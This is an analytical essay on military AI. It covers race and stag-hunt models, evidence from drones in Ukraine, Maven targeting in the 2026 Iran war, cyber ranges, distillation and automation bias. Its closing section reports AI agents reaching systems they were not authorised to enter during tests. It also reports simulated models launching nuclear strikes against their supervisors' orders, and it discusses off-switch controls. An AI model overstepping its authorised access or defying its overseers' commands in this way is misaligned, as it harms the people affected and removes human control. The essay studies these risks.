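Researchers disagree about whether AI favours attackers. Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could help states or terrorists invent biological weapons, or help a state find its enemy's hidden nuclear forces. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat the threats to nuclear forces. On cyber operations, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe cite Saltzman (2013), who argues that the technology favours offence; Slayton (2017), who argues that it favours defence; and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019),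 who reconcile the two views with a model in which the balance changes direction as investment grows. All three studies predate today's frontier models, so we can't infer from them which side Mythos and its successors will help more.

Jervis's other condition, that rivals can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, is easier to judge, and military AI mostly fails to meet it. The NSA wanted Mythos for both defence and attack, and a rival who sees a new data centre or software contract learns little about its purpose. The purpose of some systems is clearer, such as a warship's automatic air defences, so the security dilemma is likely to be milder for air defence than for cyber tools or planning software.

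### Racing to the Precipice

In the invented example, each state either adopts or abstains. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

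A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster when e = 1 and does not mind who wins when e = 0. A high μ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A laboratory may know its budget and staff, for example, without knowing how hard the problem is. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ is the importance of capability. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for no benefit. Lowering safety stops being worthwhile when the expected gain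 equals this expected loss, ε/n. The equilibrium safety level is therefore μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity make the race more dangerous, and a larger role for capability makes it safer.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level in equilibrium equals its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. Between two bitter enemies (e = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by taking no precautions.

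For two such enemies with μ at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

- nobody knows any capability: 0%
- each team knows only its own: 33%
- each team knows both: 42%

Knowing a rival's capability raises the danger because strong teams may then cut corners too. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. When capabilities are public, any two teams close in capability will cut corners, even if both are strong.

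The effect of openness about capabilities depends on the teams' enmity (μ). When μ is 1, two teams face a 67% risk whether each knows both teams' capabilities or only its own. When μ is 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if it knows both. Openness can help moderate rivals, but it can also harm bitter ones.

Several of the model's assumptions fit armed forces poorly. It assumes that the race has an end point and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Armies installing targeting software reach no such end point, and the army that comes second can have accidents too. The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin.

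### What happens when the leader might lose

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which better performance makes victory more likely but not certain. How much more likely depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. A state ahead by 0.1 in performance wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 88% of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the best performer is certain to win.

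Decisive races, in which a small lead is likely to win, are generally more dangerous because a state can greatly improve its odds by cutting safety slightly. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, the measure of decisiveness, was above about 6. Below that, states that learned they were far apart competed less, which reduced danger more than corner-cutting by states that learned they were close increased it. The warning about knowing too much therefore applies only if small leads decide races.

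Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried. By 1961, when it discovered the error, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information might have prevented the rush. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the case to illustrate the model, so it is not a test of the model. The case also shows a rapid build-up rather than neglected precautions.

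In an extension closer to military adoption, the total risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. Each side then bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness, so it takes less care and the total risk rises.

A lead of a few months in models is unlikely to settle a war by itself. This suggests that military AI is not very decisive (a fairly low m), which is a reason to tell rivals more about what one's systems can do. A few months may matter more in cyber operations, as the argument over Mythos suggested. But states choose their precautions based on how decisive they *believe* the race to be. A department that tells its staff "speed wins" encourages them to assume a high m, which in the model leads them to give up more safety, even if the slogan is wrong.

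### What happens when the competitors can wait

Both of these models treat the race as a single decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models it over time, so a state can postpone deployment until it understands the technology better. Two states advance through three levels of knowledge at random intervals. In each period, each state may deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deployment is safe at the third level. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

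In one simulation, making a technology safer could make a disaster more likely. With low enmity and one state ahead, both states deployed their most powerful versions of the technology when each attempt carried a disaster risk below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard waited, and above 20% both waited. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore have increased the total risk, because both states would have deployed instead of waiting.

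The same thing happens in the invented example. With a at 4.5, both states abstain and run a 2% risk. If better engineering brings a down to 0.9, both adopt and the risk rises to 4.8%. There is still reason to make military AI safer when states are going to deploy it anyway. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, each further improvement reduces the danger once both sides are deploying their most powerful versions at every stage. Reducing enmity never increases the danger at any stage of that model.

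Stafford and colleagues' other main result is that a close race can be safer than an uneven one if enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to win by gambling. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found danger in a close race when capabilities are public. A state that has caught up can achieve the same performance with less risk, and it has a fair chance of winning if it waits. A state that is somewhat behind has neither advantage, and one that is very far behind gives up. Hatz summarises the paper as a warning about closely matched competitors, but that warning applies only when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak.

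If American experts are right that China is about six months behind in frontier models, it resembles the capable laggard more than the hopeless one. Export controls that keep it slightly behind could then make it less careful. That conclusion assumes that waiting is worthwhile. The results were largely similar when the authors assumed that even the third level of knowledge carries a risk. They did not model a race in which one side can give up once it is far enough behind, but they expect corner-cutting in such a race to peak just before that point. Where there are several equilibria, they report the least dangerous one, so the danger between real rivals could be greater.

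### Is a race to superintelligence a stag hunt?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that people who want the United States to race to superintelligence have modelled the contest as the wrong game. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are well-informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. From these they conclude that the United States should not race, because a larger advantage brings greater dangers of preventive attack and loss of control, and because whoever controlled the superintelligence at home could overthrow the government.

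On these assumptions, racing is so dangerous that if each state trusted the other to abstain, it would rather abstain too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With those numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is greater than one in nine. This is why they think checking compliance need not be perfect.

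The result depends on the gap between 10 and 2. If a lone racer got 12, the same table would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman defend the ranking with arguments about war, loss of control and tyranny, but they decline to estimate how likely loss of control is. Their own example shows why the estimate matters. A government believes that its superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one instead, with results at least as bad. The government will build the superintelligence unless it can bring the 20% below 10%, for instance through a treaty.

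The argument also does not apply to the AI that armed forces are now installing, which gives no state a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. A present-day system can still produce a stag hunt if the harm from its accidents outweighs what a lone adopter would gain.

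*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad the loss of control must be for a pause to serve a state's own interests. Two states choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. The paper varies the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about who will succeed, and the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely.

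For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty, the formulas give two thresholds similar to the earlier ones at 1 and 4. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances of winning. When the states are unequal, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, as A and B did above.

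The 15% is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Another author, Leonard Dung, co-wrote the two earlier critiques of racing, so the paper is not independent of them.

Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a pause currently looks small, but they argue that it is growing because governments now see loss of control as more harmful than they once did. But the government actions they list, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the Bletchley summit, date from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's later promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. In these models a state weighs the danger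 as its leaders see it, and leaders in Washington may now see less danger than they did when those measures began.

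## How much military advantage has AI given so far?

In the games above, a state's best choice depends partly on how much it gains by adopting AI while its rival does not. Advocates of adoption assume this gain is large and lasting. The public evidence comes mainly from drones in Ukraine, US Army exercises, Israel's campaign in Gaza and the American air war against Iran in 2026. Most of the figures come from people who built, bought or commanded the systems. The figures measure how quickly a force chose its targets or how often it hit them, and a force can improve at both without getting closer to winning.

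### Drone guidance in Ukraine

The AI on most Ukrainian attack drones flies only the last stretch to the target. A soldier steers the drone by watching its camera feed and locks on once a vehicle or trench comes into view, and then the onboard software takes over. Jammers around valuable equipment cut the radio link within 200 to 300 metres, just where the pilot most needs it, but a drone that has already locked on can continue without the link.

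Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate of the benefit in March 2025. She reported in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

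Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, but she had no trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software, so the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Her interviewees said highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time by hand. A Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same range in 2024 for manually controlled drones in general, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Guidance multiplies hits by 3.5 to 8 if the baseline is 10–20%, and by 1.4 to 2.7 if it is 30–50%. Weak pilots therefore gain the most. This is valuable to an army short of people, because a soldier can learn to use a guided drone in a day or less. Crews also count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success, so a hit does not always disable a tank.

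Sellers report similar numbers. In The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes vision modules for about $70 each, said one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with his products, though he called the results preliminary. Bondar told the same newspaper she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. These modules are not frontier AI either, since they run small models on cheap chips. The newspaper's reporter compared their lock-on feature to focus tracking in a good camera.

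In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought the following year, and calculated that this would increase their killing power twelve-fold. But if the number of drones stays the same and half of them become four times as likely to hit, the total number of hits would be only 2.5 times as high.

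The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that both Russia and Ukraine were adding limited machine learning to new drones. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Russia claims a 77.7% hit rate for the Lancet, a drone that circles over an area before diving at its target. That figure is at least as hard to check as the Ukrainian ones. If both sides' claims are roughly right, guidance has made the front deadlier without giving either side a clear lead.

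### Maven and the 20-person targeting cell

The Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. Computer vision marks possible targets, and an officer checks them, compares the aircraft or guns that could strike them, and sends the order from the same screen. Drew Cukor, the retired marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

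*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the system in a series of exercises, matched the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many consider the most efficient in American military history. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the 2003 cell.

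The comparison is hard to interpret. Probasco was studying how the army built the software. She interviewed people involved in the project and watched one development exercise, but she did not define "performance" or explain how anyone had compared the two cells. The 2003 cell worked in a real war, whereas the 18th Airborne's units fired at practice targets. Ordinary software may also account for much of the improvement. Without Maven, the army's fire-support staff had no easy access to satellite images and handled strike requests manually, so a shared map and digital approval process would have saved labour even without AI.

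If the result holds in wartime, it frees nearly 2,000 people for other work. It does not give the army more missiles to fire.

Maven gained language models in late 2024, and the evidence on them is weaker still. An unnamed official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figure without a measurement to support it.

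### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

Israel's Habsora system recommended targets in Gaza. A long list of recommendations may reflect better intelligence or a lower threshold for what counts as a target. Israel also controlled the air over Gaza and faced an enemy with no air force, so the number of places it bombed does not show how much the software contributed. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations panel said that AI was used more transparently and on a larger scale in the Iran war than in earlier conflicts, including Gaza.

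The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the White House's count, they struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, about 340 a day. The White House called them all legitimate military targets, although a strike on the first day killed more than 170 people at a school.

Staff at US Central Command used Maven with Anthropic's Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders could ask the combined system for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by importance. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports that sources told the Washington Post the system had suggested hundreds of targets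 and supplied their coordinates.

Experts disagree about how unusual the pace was. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The second comparison is easier to check because its baseline is an actual campaign rather than a judgement of what had been possible. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes at such speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also describes the scale and pace as new. It adds that AI performs particular tasks in the targeting process, such as tracking objects or matching weapons to targets, rather than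 carrying out the whole process from raw data to approved target.

How much of the work a frontier model did is also unclear. According to CSIS, Anthropic had powered all of Maven's language-model features, but IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports an official's claim about Grok. *AI in Iran* (2026), from the market-analysis firm Forecast International, argues that Maven mattered more than Claude and that even Maven is not best described as an "AI targeting system". The campaign therefore cannot show what the newest models added to older computer vision and a shared map.

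In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that peak daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, rose by 4,425% and at one point reached about 20 billion. This shows that staff relied heavily on the AI system, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what they had achieved with it.

The pace has other possible explanations. A former intelligence officer who now teaches at Georgia Tech credits decades of American investment in infrastructure and skilled people, without which no model would have been much use. The United States also had a second air force fighting alongside it. Two fellows of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, point out in Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) that the United States entered the war with a detailed plan for this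 kind of bombing. Planners had probably identified many of the first day's targets long before the war, in which case the 1,000 strikes reflect years of preparation as well as fast software.

### Faster targeting and the outcome of the war

American officers valued Maven's speed because it was supposed to let them keep hitting Iran's forces before those forces could recover. Yet US intelligence assessments from early May found that Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its pre-war missiles. It had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. The White House rejected the assessments and insisted that Iran's military had been "crushed".

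The United States was limited more by its supply of munitions than by its ability to find Iran's missiles. It had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to save some for possible wars with China or North Korea. It therefore tried to seal the entrances to many underground sites instead of destroying everything inside, and Iran reopened many of them. American forces also fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk missiles, about ten times what the Pentagon buys in a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they used up the army's stock of its newest ground-launched missile. General Dan Caine, America's most senior military officer, told Congress that the military still had enough munitions for its tasks.

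Faster targeting can make such shortages worse, because a force that finds targets more quickly runs out of missiles sooner. Once missiles are scarce, AI helps most by identifying which targets are important, a benefit that a count of strikes does not measure.

Iran also used cheap drones and missiles to make the strait too dangerous for shipping. American aircraft could bomb targets across Iran from distant bases, but from there they could not protect tankers from a drone that needed only minutes to arrive. The Stimson fellows Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco say the United States won a war of destruction but lost a war of disruption. They are arguing for the Pentagon to buy different weapons, which may bias their assessment, but the closure of the strait is not in dispute.

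President Trump signed an interim deal with Iran in June without achieving any of his stated war aims, according to Deccan Herald's *Traffic flows through Strait of Hormuz as US-Iran deal takes effect*. American officials said further talks could still produce a strong nuclear agreement. Iran had also suffered, with many of its leaders dead and its economy badly damaged.

The campaign is evidence against the claim that choosing targets faster is enough to win, even against a much weaker opponent. It doesn't show that Maven failed, because a poor strategy might have gone just as badly, or worse, with slower targeting. The war also exposed gaps in how the Pentagon plans operations over a 90-day period, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

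### Cyber operations

A better model might bring quicker gains in cyber operations than in bombing. In a cyber operation, both the weapon and the target are software, and the attacker doesn't depend on a limited stock of missiles. Results from drones or air strikes are therefore a poor guide to what AI can do against a network.

Testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, measure this ability partly on simulated ranges, which are practice networks built to resemble an organisation's real one. The model has to get in, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reach a chosen target, and the testers record how far it gets. The results help compare one model with the next. A model that can complete the whole attack is a concern for owners of poorly protected networks.

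Success on a cyber range does not show that the model could defeat a defended military network. Designers normally make sure that a range has at least one route to the target, but a real network may not have one. Unless the designers add defenders, nobody notices the intruder, changes the passwords or disconnects the machine. The model can often make conspicuous mistakes without penalty, whereas a real attacker who sets off an alarm may lose access and reveal a technique that took months to develop. Military networks may run unusual equipment or have no connection to the internet. A commander also needs the attack to work at a particular hour, which may be long after the first break-in.

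The breach of Hugging Face in July showed that AI agents can get into a real company's systems. That is stronger evidence than a simulation, but a company that hosts models for the public is a much easier target than an air-defence network. The best evidence about military targets is probably secret. Officials who have seen it may be right to value frontier models highly, but outsiders can't check their judgement.

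### How long a lead lasts

The Cipher Brief cites some assessments that open Chinese models, which anyone can download, are three to six months behind the best closed American ones. It also cites broader estimates from the research group Epoch AI that put the gap at about seven months. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec warned the magazine that China also runs models it does not release, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

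*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a public ranking on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Abiri puts the gap at 1.7% in February 2025. If both figures come from the same ranking, the Chinese models stopped catching up after that and may have fallen slightly further behind. A chatbot ranking is weak evidence of which model would be more useful to an army.

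Elbaum attributes much of the narrowing to distillation, in which developers put a large number of questions to a stronger model and train a weaker one to imitate its answers. This spares them much of the data and computing power that the stronger model needed. The method works even on a closed model, as long as developers can question it, so export controls on chips cannot stop it.

It can be very cheap, though not as cheap as Elbaum's example suggests. He cites a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. But the $600 paid only for the final stage, in which the Stanford team took a Llama model that Meta had already trained and taught it with answers from an OpenAI model.

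Elbaum wants the Pentagon to place liaison staff inside AI companies and arrange a period of exclusive access to the most powerful models before their public release. Outsiders can't distil a model without querying it, so exclusive access would probably lengthen the American lead. Hegseth's 30-day target is counted from public release, so a rival could begin copying a model weeks before American forces have it.

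Battlefield systems also spread quickly. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, although encrypting the software slows this down. A lead in any one model or drone is therefore likely to last only months.

### Organisation and money

Adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz developed in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains who benefits from new ways of fighting by how much money they require and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use them. Expensive innovations favour rich states. Those that require new training, careers and doctrine favour forces that experiment. They can be hardest for old and successful forces, whose senior officers rose by mastering the previous way of fighting. When an innovation is cheap and easy to absorb, it spreads quickly and the first user's advantage soon disappears. Aircraft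 carriers required a great deal of both money and reorganisation, and only a few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little, yet some long-established militant groups never adopted it because it did not fit the way they worked.

A drone guidance module costs about $70 and soldiers need at most a day's training to use it, so the theory correctly predicts that both sides in the Ukraine war would soon have it. Maven is harder to imitate. By 2024, Central Command was supplying it with data from 179 sources, and its users depend on satellites and experienced staff that few countries have. If AI is giving any state a lasting lead, a system like this is the most likely source. Frontier models are extremely expensive to train, but the developer pays most of that cost, and an army can buy the finished model or a distilled copy.

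The United States has the money, but its progress in reorganising is mixed. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS infers that the number has since reached roughly 80,000, based on a claim by Palantir, which builds the system, that it doubles every six months. But Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that fewer than half of the Pentagon's staff were using AI by June 2026 and that the quality of their work with it remained unproven. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating Hegseth's seven priority projects and has said nothing about their status. They argue, much as Horowitz's theory would suggest, that using a capability widely matters more than fielding the most advanced version first.

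Ruzic, writing in August 2026 for a US Army War College publication, also thinks that organisation matters more than algorithms. He compares three systems of military procurement:

- The United States and its NATO allies put compliance first, and a programme typically takes five to ten years to go from concept to deployment.
- Russia sends weapons to the front early and corrects them there. The Lancet's maker responds to problems reported by operators within weeks.
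- China tries to combine advanced technology with speed by channelling commercial AI into its armed forces, setting technical standards centrally and funding the work steadily in peacetime.

Ruzic treats Ukraine separately. Its donors, volunteer engineers and front-line programmers work remarkably fast, but he thinks a country at peace could copy only some of their methods. He concludes that the West will keep its lead in technology but could still lose wars to opponents who adapt faster.

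His evidence is uneven. The Russian case relies largely on one successful weapon and on Russia's own figures. He infers the Chinese system from exercises, official papers and military articles because outsiders can't observe it directly. Russia is also fighting for territory, while US procurement rules mostly date from peacetime, so the war itself may explain much of the difference in speed. Fast adaptation has not brought Russia a quick victory. The comparison gives the Pentagon a good reason to speed up procurement, but it does not show that testing less would win wars.

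### What would count as a decisive advantage?

AI has given a decisive advantage only if it changed who won and the loser could not restore the balance in time by copying the system, hiding better or fighting differently. The clearest test would be a war between two similar forces, only one of which had the AI. The war in Ukraine is not such a test because both sides have drone guidance. Nor is the war between the United States and Iran, because the United States was far ahead in almost everything else as well as in AI. Even with those advantages, it did not stop Iran from closing the Strait of Hormuz.

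Exercises could provide some of the missing evidence without a war. The same units could fight several times with an AI system and several times without it, against a determined opponent who is free to jam, deceive and change tactics. Ruzic's proposal to test American systems in allied wars would also produce data, although allies at war can't easily hold everything else constant. No public result yet meets either standard. Secret evidence may exist, particularly in cyber operations, and better models could quickly change how much advantage AI gives.

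How much a state loses by waiting also depends on whether it is already fighting. For Ukraine, by Bondar's figures, a $70 module could save six or more drones on every target, so a delay of even a few months would mean losing many more drones. A country at peace can buy the same module later, when it works better, but it can't buy the experience of using it.

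## Does faster adoption raise the risk of accidents and unintended escalation?

Waiting to adopt military AI has drawbacks, but a state that hurries may have more accidents, and an accident between armed rivals can start a fight that neither wanted. In the invented game-theory example, whether adopting made sense at all depended on the size of this accident risk. The evidence about the risk comes from a few accidents, some experiments on people and a number of simulations, so it is more useful for understanding how accidents and escalation happen than for estimating how often they do.

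Haste can mean that a force puts a system into service quickly, with less testing, or that it uses the system to make decisions quickly. Either can cause problems without the other, because a well-tested system can still leave its users too little time to decide, and a badly tested one can fail even when they take their time.

### Failure outside tested conditions

Developers train and test a system on a sample of situations. In war, it also encounters conditions outside that sample, such as smoke, jamming, damaged sensors or enemy attempts to fool the software. The system still produces an answer, which may look as reliable as the correct ones did in testing, and the crew acts on it.

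The best-known case is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in separate incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the object-tracking software and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An automated aid made the first error, but the crews' organisation had also got used to leaving the system on its automatic settings. The Patriot had already served in the 1991 Gulf War, so the accidents show that years of service don't remove this danger. They provide little evidence about whether fast adoption makes it worse.

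General-purpose models are harder to test because users can ask them almost anything. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon's older AI systems do one task and stay fixed, while the new models do many tasks and change constantly, so a single test before deployment is no longer enough. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark that measures how often models make things up. Leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, and to as many as 94% of questions about things that did not exist. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the questions about non-existent things were designed to mislead them, so these figures don't show how often a model would make errors when summarising a real intelligence report. But the wide range means that a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

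### Over-reliance on machine advice

When a system is usually right, its users tend to stop checking it and so miss its occasional errors. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that deserves to be followed.

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member" described as either an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could change theirs. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

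People switched answers 23% of the time. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was highest, at 25%, for people with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most. The differences are modest, and switching is an imperfect measure of bias because someone who switches to the right answer has used the advice well.

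A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), came closer to measuring the bias itself. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer by looking, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When only trials with wrong AI advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for other differences.

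This is encouraging for armies that train their officers, but it doesn't prove that training caused the difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common. Cadets with an easy task and nothing at stake may also behave differently from officers who are tired after weeks of war.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is doubtful. They say they looked at trials where the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Yet their table includes 516 cadet trials, roughly the number expected if every easy round with AI advice were counted (236 cadets, five rounds, four conditions in nine). Many of the "rejections" may therefore be trials in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

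Overriding a military system when it is right can be deadly. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Better software does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a targeting aid is wrong in 10% of cases and officers catch eight in ten of its errors, so 2% of its recommendations are uncaught errors. A better aid is wrong in only 4% of cases, but the officers trust it more and catch only four in ten of its errors. Uncaught errors rise to 2.4% of recommendations, and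 the better aid also produces more recommendations per day.

### Disputed strikes in Gaza and Iran

Early reports about Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to search databases for suspected militants, described officers approving its suggestions within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong. In their view, the strikes reflected the threshold of certainty that Israeli commanders had chosen. If so, the people who set the threshold were responsible for the errors it let through, and more careful operators would have made little difference. Software tests would also miss the danger of a low threshold, because the software would be working as intended.

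The American strike on an Iranian school cannot be classed as an AI accident just because the campaign relied heavily on Maven. One would also have to know whether the software proposed the building as a target, whether its information about the site was out of date, and what the officers who approved the strike had checked. If the information was out of date, a person relying on it could have made the same mistake. Without those findings, the strike counts among the war's harms but is not evidence of a fault in a model.

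### Opposing systems that react to each other

Two systems can cause a crisis even if each works as designed. For example, one side's software might detect drones near its border and start jamming them. The other side's software could treat the jamming as a sign of attack and switch on its air-defence radars. The first side's software could then classify the active radars as a threat and recommend striking them. All this could take less than a minute, before either commander has learned why the drones were there.

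The clearest real example is the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Exchanges can suspend trading when this happens, but armed rivals have no comparable authority over them, and each may fear being attacked if it pauses first.

Militaries value this speed. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Iran war, said AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", as quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. That speed was an advantage against Iran, which could not match it. If both sides had it, each would try to act before the other understood what was happening. No two such forces have fought a war, so judgments about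 how dangerous this would be rest more on reasoning than on evidence.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent receives a goal and tools, such as file access or the ability to run programs, and works out the steps itself. It may take the quickest route to the goal even if its operators did not intend that route. In 2026, agents being tested more than once reached real computer systems they were not authorised to enter.

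Direct orders may not prevent this. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which some of twelve models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. The settings were fictional and the models are no longer new, but both the simulations and the real breaches suggest that written instructions don't reliably restrain an agent. Operators need limits that don't depend on the agent's compliance, such as blocked connections, expiring passwords and an off switch it can't access.

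Such limits are practical for an agent that handles supply requests on the army's own network. They are much harder to apply to an agent that attacks foreign networks, because its job is to get past other people's barriers. Its operators could keep a constant link to it, but the link might reveal the agent. If they let it work without one, they may be unable to recall it.

If such an agent were sent to map an air-defence network and moved into a connected system that controls a power grid, the victim would probably see this as a deliberate attack. The attacker could prove it was an accident only by revealing the operation. A company whose agent escapes from a test can apologise and publish a report, but a military in a crisis may be unwilling to do so.

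The 2026 breaches do not show how often this would happen, because they were a handful of incidents among an unknown number of tests.

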